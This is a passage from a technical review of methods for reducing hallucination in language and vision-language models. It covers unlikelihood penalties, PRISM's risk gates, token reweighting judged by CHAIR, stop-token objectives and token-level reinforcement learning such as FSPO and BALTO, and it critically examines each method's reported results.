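Gradient ascent helped only at an ε of about 0.01, where the ordinary loss has 99 times the weight of the penalty. Higher values made the summaries worse and eventually destroyed the model's ability to write coherent text. Task vector negation tolerated moderate values, and unlikelihood still helped at 0.7. The difference between gradient ascent and unlikelihood is consistent with their gradients, because gradient ascent keeps pushing down the probability of tokens that the model has already learned to avoid, and unlikelihood does not.

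### A contradictory score and a missing one

BARTScore, which scores text by the probability a BART model gives it, ranks the four SAMSum models in the reverse order to G-Eval. Huang and colleagues suspect that BARTScore is unsuitable here because their methods train models to lower token probabilities. This explanation is incomplete, because the BART model is separate from the summariser. To lower the score, the training would have to change the summariser's wording to text that BART also gives a lower probability.

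The lower scores could also reflect lost content. Huang and colleagues describe BARTScore as the probability of generating the source from the summary. A summary that omits much of a conversation would make the conversation harder to reconstruct, so it would score lower even if everything in it were correct. But the results are too inconsistent to establish this, since unlikelihood training raised BARTScore for all four models on CNN/DailyMail.

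BARTScore also measures faithfulness poorly in dialogue summaries. *ED-FAITH* (Huang, Celikyilmaz and Li, 2022) found a correlation of only 0.18 between a standard version of BARTScore and human ratings on SAMSum. Further training, including unlikelihood training on corrupted summaries, raised the correlation to 0.34.

Huang and colleagues report no direct measure of informativeness, though one would help settle the matter. Their appendix contains more faithfulness scores and the prompts they used, but no figures for length, ROUGE or coverage of the source.

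The paper includes one example summary from each method. In the conversation, Pam has to shop, cook and clean for a birthday, so she asks Robert to pick up balloons, and he asks her to text him the shop's address. The baseline summary gives her reasons but wrongly has Robert providing the address. The gradient ascent and unlikelihood summaries correct this but omit the shopping, cooking and cleaning, and they are shorter, at 30 and 37 words compared with the baseline's 45. The task vector summary keeps the chores but wrongly has Pam asking for help with them. One example cannot show how often this happens, but it shows how a summary can score better on faithfulness while conveying less.

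### Limiting the penalty with risk scores and gates

In *PRISM*, Xu, Zheng and Song (2026) use a much gentler penalty to train general assistants. They keep the ordinary loss on every token of the training response and add an unlikelihood loss, which they call a complement loss, on some of the tokens that state facts. They train on 265,568 questions and instructions from real users, with responses written by the language model DeepSeek-V3.

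A preprocessing step breaks each response into small factual claims, marks the words that express them and records which claims depend on earlier ones. Each sentence gets a risk score from 0 (well supported) to 1 (unsupported). A sentence also inherits the highest risk among the sentences it directly relies on. Suppose "Mr Hale is 71" has a risk of 0.8, and the next, "At that age, cold water is especially dangerous", has a risk of only 0.1 on its own. PRISM gives both a risk of 0.8. Inheritance goes back only one step, so a third sentence that relied only on the second would inherit 0.1.

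All the factual tokens in a sentence share its risk. The penalty applies to one of them only if it passes two tests, or gates:

- The token must currently be the model's top prediction. If the model gives "71" a probability of 0.02 and prefers "man", there is no penalty.
- The token must remain the top prediction after a hypothetical cut, in which PRISM multiplies its probability by 1 minus the risk and shares out the rest among the other tokens in proportion.

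For example, suppose a token has a probability of 0.9 and its closest rival has 0.05. At a risk of 0.5, the cut would lower the token to 0.45 and raise the rival to about 0.28, so the penalty applies. At a risk of 0.8, the token would fall to 0.18 and the rival would rise to 0.41, so the penalty doesn't apply. The penalty stops applying at a risk of about 0.63.

The size of the penalty is proportional to the risk, but a high risk also makes the second gate more likely to close. At a risk of 1, the hypothetical cut reduces the token's probability to zero, so the gate always closes and the riskiest claims get no penalty. Xu and colleagues justify the gate as a way to keep the penalty from steering the model towards a different continuation, but when the model has invented someone's age, a developer would want a different continuation.

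### A cap on confidence

Even when both gates are open, PRISM does not try to eliminate the token. The ordinary loss still pushes it up while the complement loss pushes it down. If c is the risk multiplied by λ, the overall strength of the penalty, the loss for that token is:

−log p − c log(1 − p)

The ordinary loss raises the token's logit with strength 1 − p, and the penalty lowers it with strength cp. The two balance when 1 − p = cp, which gives:

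p = 1/(1 + c)

The loss is lowest at this value because the upward push is stronger below it and the downward push is stronger above it. With a λ of 0.1 and a risk of 0.5, c is 0.05 and the loss is lowest at a probability of about 0.95. Raising λ to 1 lowers that probability to 0.67. The penalty therefore caps the model's confidence in a risky token, but a program that always picks the most probable token will still write it.

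This calculation ignores that PRISM averages the ordinary loss over all tokens but the complement loss over factual tokens only, which makes the effective c larger and the cap lower. It also assumes that the gates stay open and that the model treats each context separately. In practice, lower confidence in risky claims during training may carry over to new questions, where the correct answer's probability is closer to that of the wrong one.

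### What PRISM achieved

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned three models and compared PRISM with ordinary training. Their factual score averages three tests. HHEM uses a detector to check whether a given text supports the output, while PopQA and TriviaQA count correct answers to questions when the model is given five retrieved passages. The general score averages tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions.

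| Model | Factual, ordinary | Factual, PRISM | General, ordinary | General, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.01 | 74.49 | 75.35 | 77.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.98 | 75.73 | 73.86 | 77.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.47 | 72.91 | 47.31 | 47.97 |

PRISM also had a higher factual average than SEAL and NOVA on all three models. SEAL lets a model reject training targets, and NOVA filters the training data. On Qwen3-4B, PRISM led NOVA by only 0.14 points.

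The gains are small, especially for faithfulness. Scores on HHEM, the test that most closely measures faithfulness, rose by 0.5 points on Qwen3-4B, 0.3 on Qwen3-8B and 1.6 on Llama. Scores could also rise if a model made fewer claims, and Xu and colleagues do not report how long or detailed the outputs were.

Most of the general improvement on Qwen3-8B comes from IFEval, the instruction-following test, where the score rose from 45.66 to 61.92. The smaller Qwen3-4B scored 60.81 with ordinary training, so the 8B baseline looks unusually low. The paper reports one score for each setting, with no measure of how much it would vary between training runs.

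Varying the strength of the penalty on Qwen3-4B gives another reason for caution:

| λ | Factual average | General average | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 74.01 | 75.35 | 60.81 |
| 0.01 | 73.65 | 74.23 | 53.42 |
| 0.1 | 74.49 | 77.06 | 63.40 |
| 0.5 | 73.81 | 73.33 | 51.76 |
| 1.0 | 74.10 | 73.85 | 54.53 |

Only a λ of 0.1 beats ordinary training on both averages, and this is the setting used for the Qwen3-4B result in the previous table. As λ increases, the factual scores go down, up, down and up again. They do not clearly support the trade-off Xu and colleagues see, in which a stronger penalty improves factual performance but reduces general ability.

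A λ of 0.01 should hardly change anything, because at a risk of 0.5 it would cap the probability at about 0.995. Yet the IFEval score fell by more than seven points. Random variation between runs could explain this, and if so it could also explain PRISM's gains on this model. The apparent damage to general ability comes entirely from IFEval, since the average of the other three general tests is slightly higher at every λ above zero than with ordinary training.

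Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with parts of the method removed. One variant, described as keeping the factual masking but not the reallocation of probability, scored slightly below ordinary fine-tuning, with 73.84 against 74.01 on facts and 74.99 against 75.35 on general tests. It is unclear whether this is evidence that masking alone does not help, because the paper does not make clear exactly what the variant masks. It may drop risky factual spans from the ordinary loss, like a separate "knowledge mask" baseline that the paper describes but gives no results for. Or it may use the mask only to choose where an ungated penalty applies, in which case it does not test masking in the usual sense. The differences from ordinary fine-tuning are also smaller than the unexplained swings between values of λ.

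## Weights for models that describe images

When a vision-language model describes a picture, the picture is the source. In these models, an image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, and a language model takes those vectors and the text so far as input. Developers fine-tune vision-language models with the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

Language models wrote many of the reference descriptions and made mistakes in them. In *Seeing the Image*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2024) sampled 100 descriptions from each of two widely used collections, ShareGPT4V and the detailed captions in LLaVA-Instruct. Three annotators judged that about half of the sampled descriptions contained words that contradicted the picture.

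### Counting invented objects

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced the usual measure, CHAIR. It covers 80 types of object in COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs. A program finds the object words in a description and maps synonyms to the right type, such as "player" to "person". It then checks whether people outlined that object in the picture or named it in their own captions. There are two scores:

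- Caption-level CHAIR is the share of descriptions that name at least one object missing from the picture.
- Object-level CHAIR is the share of all the objects named that are missing from the picture.

Researchers often also report object recall, the share of the objects in the picture that the description names. Suppose a photograph of Mr Hale's rescue shows a person, a boat and a truck, and a model writes "A man sits in a boat beside a dog." One of the three objects it names is invented, so object-level CHAIR is 1/3, and the description counts as hallucinated at caption level. Recall is 2/3 because the description leaves out the truck.

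*Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) points out that CHAIR cannot detect a wrong colour or a wrong spatial relationship, and that it penalises correct objects that the annotators left out. CHAIR also ignores context, according to *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026). If a description of an empty park calls it a great place for people to spend an afternoon, CHAIR counts "people" as a hallucination.

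The caption-level score also depends heavily on length, since one error fails a description, however long it is. In 2018, between 7.4% and 17.7% of the short captions that Rohrbach and colleagues tested named an object that wasn't in the image. For the 100-word descriptions below, the figure is often above 50%. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) also found more hallucination in long captions than in short ones.

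### Measuring how much a word depends on the picture

Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-Negative Tokens*, set token weights without a detector. They run the model on each reference twice, once with the original picture and once with a copy so noisy that almost nothing is recognisable. Each token gets a score for what they call visual dependence:

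d = (p_clean − p_noisy) / max(p_clean, p_noisy)

Here p_clean and p_noisy are the probabilities the model gives the token with the clean and noisy versions of the picture. The score lies between −1 and 1. Shen and colleagues call a token image-positive if its score is at least 0.25, image-negative if it is below −0.25, and image-invariant in between.

Suppose a reference for the rescue photograph mentions a red canoe and a paddle, but there is no paddle in the picture. With invented probabilities, the scores might be:

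| Token | Clean picture | Noisy picture | d | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.75 | image-positive |
| a | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 | image-invariant |
| paddle | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.75 | image-negative |

Shen and colleagues tested two opposite weightings. To emphasise image-negative tokens, they set s to −d for tokens with a negative score and to 0 for the rest. To emphasise image-positive tokens, they set s to d for tokens with a positive score and to 0 for the rest. A softmax turns these values into weights:

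wₜ = T exp(τsₜ) / Σᵢ exp(τsᵢ)

T is the number of tokens, so the weights average 1. The setting τ, called the temperature, controls how uneven the weights are. At τ = 0 every weight is 1.

In the main experiments τ is 0.5, which makes the weighting mild. No token can have more than about 1.65 (e^0.5) times the weight of another in the same description. If 10 tokens out of 100 score −0.75 and the rest score zero or higher, emphasising image-negative tokens gives those 10 a weight of 1.39 and the other 90 a weight of 0.96.

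### Dependence is not support

Visual dependence measures how the picture changes a prediction, which is only a proxy for whether the picture supports the word. In the example, "paddle" is the hallucination. A canoe makes a paddle likely, but the clean picture makes it less likely because it shows no paddle. "Paddle" is therefore an image-negative token, and emphasising such tokens would increase its weight.

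Supported words can also be image-negative. If the clean picture makes "canoe" much more probable, "boat" in the reference may become less probable, even though it is correct. A word for a hallucinated object can be image-positive, for example when the model mistakes a floating log for a dog.

Shen and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7b, a 7-billion-parameter model, describe 500 COCO pictures to see which groups of tokens contain hallucinations. Image-invariant tokens contained most of the invented objects, but also most of the correct ones. About 95% of hallucinations were within three tokens of an image-invariant token. This is weak evidence of a link, because most tokens are image-invariant, so nearly every word is close to one.

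They also found that most image-negative tokens were words that don't name objects. But the model wrote these descriptions with the clean picture as input, so it would seldom produce a word that the picture made less likely. The model doesn't write the reference, so a reference may contain many more words like "paddle".

*Not All Tokens See Equally* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a related score, which compares the model's full next-token distribution with and without the picture. Objects that were in the picture had a higher average score than hallucinated ones. That supports some connection between the score and hallucination, but a difference in averages doesn't show that a cut-off could separate the two groups. The score also reflects a word's position in the description. *CRoPS* (2026) reports that the picture's influence on the next token falls drastically as the output gets longer.

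### Both weightings in five settings

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned four models, one of them on two datasets. They trained for two passes through the data in each run and began weighting after the first, so that the model could learn enough about images for the scores to be meaningful. The table gives caption-level CHAIR, where lower is better, and object recall, where higher is better. "Negative" and "positive" show which tokens the weighting emphasised.

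| Model and data | CHAIR, ordinary | CHAIR, negative | CHAIR, positive | Recall, ordinary | Recall, negative | Recall, positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7b, Details 23k | 54.2 | 51.2 | 56.8 | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7b, Instruct 150k | 57.0 | 48.8 | 52.2 | 78.7 | 77.6 | 79.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13b, Details 23k | 54.6 | 51.0 | 52.4 | 77.3 | 76.6 | 77.8 |
| PaliGemma-3b, Details 23k | 51.0 | 47.8 | 52.8 | 76.3 | 74.4 | 79.1 |
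| Bunny-8b, SVIT 71k | 44.4 | 40.4 | 44.0 | 74.4 | 73.5 | 75.9 |

Emphasising image-negative tokens lowered CHAIR in all five settings and recall in four. Shen and colleagues also trained four already fine-tuned models for one more pass with this emphasis. Compared with an extra pass of ordinary training, it lowered both CHAIR and recall in all four. For LLaVA-1.5-7b, CHAIR fell from 48.8 to 42.4 and recall from 77.9 to 76.5.

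Emphasising image-positive tokens raised recall in all five settings, while caption-level CHAIR rose in only two and object-level CHAIR in three. On LLaVA-1.5-7b with the Instruct data, this weighting improved recall and both CHAIR scores. Shen and colleagues conclude that it gives richer descriptions but also more hallucination, though these results show a less regular trade-off than they suggest.

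The benefit of the image-negative weighting is in doubt when faithfulness is measured with a second metric, FaithScore. It breaks a description into small facts and uses a visual model to check each one, so it covers more than the 80 object types. Emphasising image-negative tokens raised the score in only two of the five settings. The models may have named fewer invented objects without becoming more accurate about the rest of the picture.

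It is also unclear why the weighting would work. Shen and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to suppressing the tokens most likely to contain hallucinations, but those tokens lose only about 4% of their weight in the 100-token example above.

### How much could be chance

Each result comes from a single training run. On 500 pictures, a common size for a CHAIR test, a difference of three points amounts to only 15 descriptions. Shen and colleagues' filtering experiment suggests that scores can change by more than that without a clear cause.

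In that experiment, they added up the visual dependence of all the tokens in each training example, removed the examples with the highest or lowest totals, and trained LLaVA-1.5-7b on the rest of the Instruct data with the ordinary loss. For comparison, they also removed examples at random.

| Examples removed | Caption-level CHAIR | Recall | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 78.7 | 105.3 |
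| Random 10% | 52.8 | 78.6 | 101.4 |
| Random 20% | 50.4 | 78.3 | 99.3 |
| Lowest 10% | 49.2 | 78.3 | 99.6 |
| Lowest 20% | 46.8 | 78.4 | 100.2 |
| Highest 10% | 44.4 | 76.9 | 100.8 |
| Highest 20% | 48.4 | 75.2 | 102.5 |

The image-negative weighting's largest improvement was a drop in CHAIR from 57.0 to 48.8. In the same setting, deleting a random 20% of the data lowered CHAIR by 6.6 points from the same baseline, so the weighted model is ahead of random deletion by only 1.6 points. The baseline was probably an unlucky run that produced long descriptions with many errors, which would also explain why the opposite weighting lowered CHAIR here.

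In *Less is More*, Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) also removed a random 20% of this dataset when training an older LLaVA model. Caption-level CHAIR barely changed, from 35.4 to 35.5, but the average length rose from 57.8 to 68.9 words and recall fell from 64.8 to 61.9. Random deletion therefore doesn't reliably reduce hallucination, but it can noticeably change the results.

The targeted filters did better than random ones of the same size. Removing the 10% of examples with the highest visual dependence gave the lowest CHAIR, 44.4, but lowered recall by 1.8 points. Removing the 20% with the highest dependence was worse on both measures. Removing the examples with the lowest dependence left recall almost unchanged, and at 20% CHAIR was 3.6 points lower than with the random filter.

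The temperature results are better evidence that the weighting has a real effect, at least on one model. Shen and colleagues varied the temperature τ while emphasising image-negative tokens. The row for τ = 0 shows ordinary training.

| τ | PaliGemma CHAIR | PaliGemma recall | LLaVA-1.5-7b CHAIR | LLaVA-1.5-7b recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.0 | 76.3 | 54.2 | 78.3 |
| 0.25 | 49.8 | 76.4 | 52.2 | 77.9 |
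| 0.5 | 47.8 | 74.4 | 51.2 | 78.4 |
| 1.0 | 46.8 | 74.5 | 52.0 | 77.0 |
| 1.5 | 44.4 | 74.0 | 51.8 | 75.9 |

On PaliGemma, CHAIR fell at every step, which is unlikely to be random variation. On LLaVA, raising τ from 0.5 to 1.5 lowered recall by 2.5 points and did not improve CHAIR further.

Judging by the nine comparisons, reweighting probably reduces invented objects slightly, usually with a small loss of correct ones. The size of the effect is uncertain, and newer models may have less to gain. *Attention Reallocation* (2025) reports a caption-level CHAIR of 30.0 for Qwen2-VL before any correction, well below the baselines here.

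### Giving more weight to words that depend on the picture

Xiao and colleagues use a similar score, but only to favour words that depend on the image. Their method, CAL, takes a token's logit with the picture, subtracts its logit without the picture, limits the difference to between 1 and 5, and averages it over three neighbouring tokens to get a weight. It then divides by the sum of the weights to keep the loss on the same scale. If a reference mentions a black car that isn't in the picture, CAL would give "a black car" a low weight. It would also reduce the weight of "paddle" in the canoe example.

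CAL can make one token count up to five times as much as another, a much stronger contrast than Shen and colleagues' default. It improved scores on most tests of captioning and of reading text in pictures. To test CAL on faulty references, Xiao and colleagues swapped the descriptions of 10%, 20% or 30% of the training pictures, and its scores fell less than those of ordinary training. But a swapped description is a far cruder fault than one invented object, and Xiao and colleagues did not measure CHAIR. On POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, CAL changed scores by −0.7 to +1.8 points across nine models.

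Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupled Proxy Alignment*, weight tokens by the difference in probability rather than in logits. They first adapt a copy of the language model to the style of the captions, so that later training can focus on the pictures. The two changes raised the average score on eight general tests in all nine combinations of model and dataset. CHAIR was not among those tests either, so neither method's results settle whether favouring image-dependent words increases hallucination.

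### Why the stop token governs length

A model ends its description by generating a stop token. Each reference description contains only one, but changing its weight can change the length of every description the model writes.

Suppose reference descriptions stop after any given sentence 20% of the time. If the stop token has weight w and the first token of a further sentence has weight 1, the loss is lowest when the model's probability of stopping is 0.2w / (0.2w + 0.8). Descriptions sampled from the model's probabilities then average 1 + 4/w sentences, which is five at w = 1, nine at w = 0.5 and three at w = 2.

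A weighting meant for content can therefore change length by accident. The stop token often depends little on the picture, so a scheme that favours other tokens would reduce its weight. Shen and colleagues found that reducing this weight too far could affect length, and they never set it below 1. In the five settings above, average lengths with their weightings stayed within about 6% of those from ordinary training. In the extra pass on already fine-tuned models, the largest difference was an increase of about 8%, for PaliGemma.

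Yue and colleagues instead use the stop token to reduce hallucination. They argue that many references contain more detail than a model can make out in the picture, so ordinary training teaches the model to keep writing after it has run out of things it can recognise. Wherever the reference continues, training lowers the stop token's logit, as it does for every token other than the correct one.

Yue and colleagues' objective leaves the stop token out of the softmax at those positions, so the token gets no gradient there. Where the reference ends, they keep the ordinary loss, which raises the stop token's probability. No part of the loss directly lowers it any more. In the five-sentence example, always stopping after the first sentence would then give the lowest loss. A real model, however, can use the picture and the text so far to tell one sentence ending from another. In their training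 run, the average probability of stopping rose and then levelled off.

They give some evidence that a model's tendency to stop depends on how much of the visible content it has already described. Adding noise to the picture made LLaVA-1.5-7b more likely to stop, while attaching a second picture or hiding the start of the text made it less likely.

After one more pass of training on the Instruct data, LLaVA-1.5-7b's caption-level CHAIR fell from 50.0 to 36.8. Recall also fell, from 77.1 to 74.3, and average length dropped from 100.6 to 76.2 words. Yue and colleagues found that the new model left out 263 hallucinated objects and 104 correct ones that the original model had named. Only about 27% of the objects in the original descriptions were hallucinated, so the new model was more likely to omit a hallucinated object than a correct one. Cutting off the ends of descriptions or using a length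 penalty gave a worse balance of CHAIR and recall.

### The price of stopping early

Shen and colleagues' comparison shows that this objective has a much larger downside when developers use it for all of fine-tuning. Each cell lists the result of ordinary training first, then the result of the stop-token objective.

| Model and data | Length in words | Caption-level CHAIR | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
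| LLaVA-1.5-7b, Details 23k | 102.1 → 62.6 | 54.2 → 30.2 | 78.3 → 69.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7b, Instruct 150k | 105.3 → 56.9 | 57.0 → 24.4 | 78.7 → 66.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13b, Details 23k | 105.2 → 74.9 | 54.6 → 39.4 | 77.3 → 71.9 |
| PaliGemma-3b, Details 23k | 100.7 → 42.2 | 51.0 → 15.8 | 76.3 → 56.1 |
| Bunny-8b, SVIT 71k | 350.1 → 311.9 | 44.4 → 40.8 | 74.4 → 74.5 |

On the Instruct data, the objective reduced CHAIR by more than half, but the descriptions were little more than half as long and mentioned far fewer of the objects in the picture. PaliGemma's recall fell by over 20 points. Because the lengths differ so much, the CHAIR scores alone don't show which model's statements are more faithful to the image.

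Bunny is an exception. Its descriptions became only 11% shorter and its recall did not fall. Its CHAIR was almost the same as with the image-negative weighting (40.8 against 40.4), and its recall was one point higher. The loss of recall therefore depends on how much the objective shortens the output, which varies widely between models.

Yue and colleagues reported similar declines when they fine-tuned the older LLaVA from the start. Recall fell from 64.8 to 55.9, and length fell from 57.8 to 36.1 words. Mixing their loss equally with the ordinary one brought recall back up only to 57.5.

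They also tried keeping the ordinary loss and filtering the data by how each example would affect prediction of the stop token. Removing the 20% of examples that most discouraged stopping cut the average output to 45.5 words. Removing the 20% that least discouraged it raised the average to 100.6 words, although the remaining references were slightly shorter on average than those in the full dataset. The strength of the training signal on the stop token affected output length more than the length of the references did.

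### Raising the weight of medical findings

A radiology report should end after the last finding, because a model that keeps writing may add things the scan doesn't show. In *Not All Tokens Matter Equally*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the stop token a weight of 5 and words for diseases a weight of 8. They trained small add-on modules for LLaVA-Med, a medical vision-language model, on 1,000 chest X-ray reports from each of two collections.

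Raising the stop token's weight from 1 to 5 shortened the average generated report from 75.0 words to 46.3 on the MIMIC-CXR collection and lengthened it from 33.9 to 45.1 on CheXpert Plus. Both changes brought the average length closer to that of the reference reports. By the sentence calculation above, a heavier stop token should only shorten reports, but that calculation applies to a model trained to convergence. In a short run on few examples, the extra weight may mainly help the model learn sooner where the references end.

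Individual reports could still be too long or too short even when their average length matched that of the references. On CheXpert Plus, the typical difference in length between a report and its reference stayed at about 19 words. On MIMIC-CXR, the share of reports more than five words too short rose from 9% to 45%.

The weight on disease words had a clearer benefit, raising the F1 score for the findings in the reports from 23.3 to 33.5 on CheXpert Plus. *SURE-Med* (2025) takes a similar approach but uses smaller weights, 1.5 or 2, for sentences that mention less common diseases.

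*Weighting What Matters* (Weers, Rueckert and Menten, 2026) tested keyword weights on reports about eye scans. It gave 2, 3.5 or 6 times the weight of other words to a list of 56 words, including "drusen" (deposits under the retina), "fluid", "several" and "no". Confusing "multiple drusen" with "no drusen" is a worse error than writing "OCT image" instead of "OCT scan" because it changes the diagnosis.

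They had the model write reports for 86 scans it had not trained on, then extracted from each report the stage of age-related macular degeneration (a disease of the retina) and the presence or absence of eight signs such as drusen and fluid. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the categories.

| Share of training data | Stage, ordinary | Stage, weighted | Signs, ordinary | Signs, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
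| 1% | 0.308 | 0.348 | 0.232 | 0.230 |
| 10% | 0.422 | 0.490 | 0.329 | 0.348 |
| 100% | 0.481 | 0.573 | 0.385 | 0.429 |

For staging, the weighted model trained on 10% of the data slightly outperformed the ordinary model trained on all of it. In the same comparison for the eight signs, the weighted model scored lower, at 0.348 against 0.385. With only 86 test reports, the exact gains are uncertain. Weers and colleagues also tried three weights at each learning rate, which gave the weighted version more chances of a good configuration.

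A higher F1 score for the signs doesn't show whether the reports contained fewer invented signs or omitted fewer real ones. Weers and colleagues did not measure other unsupported statements, or the reports' length and amount of detail. Their weights also depend only on the word, so if a reference wrongly mentioned fluid, the model would learn that error up to six times as strongly.

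## Signed weights on the model's own outputs

The methods so far weight a fixed set of training texts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training and is trained on them as soon as they are scored. Suppose a model has learned to write that Mr Hale is 68. Penalising "71" in the reference does little to change this, but "68" will appear in the model's own summaries, where training can penalise it.

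Reinforcement learning uses nearly the same mathematics as fine-tuning. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) writes the gradient of both as a sum over tokens, in which a coefficient multiplies the gradient of each token's log probability. In ordinary fine-tuning the coefficient is always 1. In reinforcement learning it depends on the advantage, a signed number that determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of a sampled token. The advantage is therefore a token weight that can be negative.

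A sampled token with probability p and advantage A gets a push of A(1 − p) on its logit, so an advantage of −1 has the same effect as gradient ascent on the token's loss. Pushing down tokens that are already improbable can ruin the model, but sampling reduces this danger. A token with probability 0.01 is sampled only about once in 100 times, so its average push is about 0.01 instead of 0.99. Most of these methods also use clipping, which typically stops pushing a token down once its probability is 20% lower than when the model sampled it.

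### One score for a whole answer

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a scorer rates each one. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the answer gets the same advantage. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar et al., 2025) shows that this is essentially supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers, with positive weights on the good ones and negative weights on the bad ones. The analysis leaves out GRPO's clipping and its penalty for drifting from the original model.

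Suppose the model writes eight summaries, and each scores 1 if it has no hallucinations and 0 otherwise. If two are clean, their tokens get an advantage of +1.73 and the tokens in the other six get −0.58. If a summary's only error is an invented age, training still lowers the probability of every token in it, including "Firefighters" and "canoe".

In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much correct text this affects. They had the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B answer each question from FinLLM-Eval, a financial benchmark, eight times. On average, only 2.77% of the tokens in an answer were hallucinated, but 94.7% of the groups of eight answers contained at least one hallucination. In nearly every group, then, a few wrong tokens could cause the rest of an answer to be penalized too.

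Part of this unfair penalty cancels out. If "canoe" appears in all eight summaries, its two advantages of +1.73 and six of −0.58 add up to about zero. A supported detail that appears only in the flawed summaries has nothing to offset its penalty. Long answers have more chances to contain an error, so details that only long answers include will be penalized most, and the model may learn to write less. If all eight summaries contain a hallucination, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

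### Reversing the sign for a sentence

In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) judge each sentence separately. Their method, FSPO, is for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) attributes these models' frequent hallucinations largely to the reasoning text.

In FSPO, a detector scores each sentence 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The whole output's score is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is correct, and GRPO's formula turns it into an advantage. FSPO then reverses the advantage's sign for the tokens of any sentence whose own score has the opposite sign. For example, the tokens of a supported sentence get +0.58 in an output with an advantage of −0.58, and the tokens of a contradicted sentence get −1.73 in an output with an advantage of +1.73.

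The size of the advantage still comes from the whole output, so in this example FSPO would penalize the same false sentence three times as heavily in the better output as in the worse one, where its advantage stays at −0.58. A sentence that scores 0 keeps the output's advantage unchanged. "Firefighters rescued a 71-year-old man" would score 0, because the article neither supports nor contradicts the age. FSPO would therefore reinforce the invented age in an otherwise good output.

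Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 questions that require several facts. Its share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. Its reasoning was also more factual than with GRPO, and similar in length. The TruthfulQA gain is in factuality, not in faithfulness to a source.

### Balancing credit within an answer

BALTO, short for Balanced Token-Level Policy Optimization, sets each token's advantage directly instead of using a score for the whole answer. A larger language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, reads the source and the answer, lists the answer's checkable claims, such as those about names, numbers, dates and relationships, and judges each one against the source. For a false or unsupported claim, it quotes the smallest part that is wrong. In "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", for example, that might be only "11.4%". If the larger model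 can't isolate the wrong part, BALTO treats the whole claim as wrong.

A program then matches the quotations to tokens and assigns the advantages. Let N− be the number of wrong tokens in an answer and N+ the number of tokens in supported claims:

- Each wrong token gets −1.
- Each token in a supported claim gets N−/N+.
- All other tokens get 0, including the correct part of a false claim.

Suppose an answer has 4 wrong tokens and 40 tokens in supported claims. Each wrong token gets an advantage of −1 and each supported token gets 4/40, or +0.1, so the advantages add up to zero. Padding the answer with another 40 supported tokens would not raise the supported tokens' total above +4, because each of the 80 would get only +0.05.

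Although the advantages sum to zero, the upward and downward pushes may not balance. If the model gave each wrong token a probability of 0.3 and each supported token 0.9, the downward pushes would total 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 and the upward ones 40 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.4. BALTO also gives every token in a fully supported answer an advantage of zero, so the model never learns directly from its best answers.

Choosing the smallest wrong part has the same weakness as masking only "71" in "aged 71". The word "aged" gets an advantage of zero, so the model can keep writing it.

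Li and colleagues prove that BALTO's updates vary less than GRPO's when 4 × (N−)², where N− is the number of wrong tokens in an answer, is on average smaller than the answer's length in tokens. The proof makes simplifying assumptions about how the tokens' gradients correlate and leaves out clipping and division by length. An answer with 4 wrong tokens meets the condition if it is longer than 64 tokens. But at the average error rate of 2.77%, the number of wrong tokens grows with length, and the condition fails beyond about 325 tokens. On one benchmark, the average gradient was 0.020 with BALTO, against 0.145 to 0.214 with the methods that score whole answers. This difference is partly expected, because most of BALTO's advantages are zero or small.

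### Results on three benchmarks

Li and colleagues tested BALTO on FinLLM-Eval, RAGTruth and ConFiQA. In ConFiQA, the passages contradict well-known facts, and the model should follow the passages. They compared BALTO with two versions of GRPO. One scores an answer 1 if it has no hallucinations and 0 otherwise, and the other scores it by the share of its claims that the source supports. They also adapted FSPO to use the same evaluator and claims as BALTO, so the FSPO results below are for a modified version of Li and Ng's method.

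Faithfulness here is the percentage of answers with no hallucinated claim. Informativeness is the percentage that make at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer to the same question. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, with faithfulness first in each cell and informativeness second:

| Training | ConFiQA | RAGTruth | FinLLM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 / – | 40.4 / – | 34.6 / – |
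| GRPO, all or nothing | 92.8 / 93.5 | 89.8 / 55.6 | 90.2 / 39.1 |
| GRPO, share of claims | 94.5 / 95.2 | 92.0 / 73.8 | 91.7 / 51.1 |
| FSPO | 94.8 / 97.3 | 73.1 / 84.9 | 59.4 / 82.0 |
| BALTO | 97.5 / 96.2 | 98.4 / 71.1 | 92.5 / 57.9 |

BALTO had the highest faithfulness on all three benchmarks, and again in repeat tests with the smaller Qwen3-4B. Its lead was sometimes small, as on FinLLM-Eval, where GRPO with the share of claims came within 0.8 points. FSPO's answers made more claims but contained far more errors on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval.

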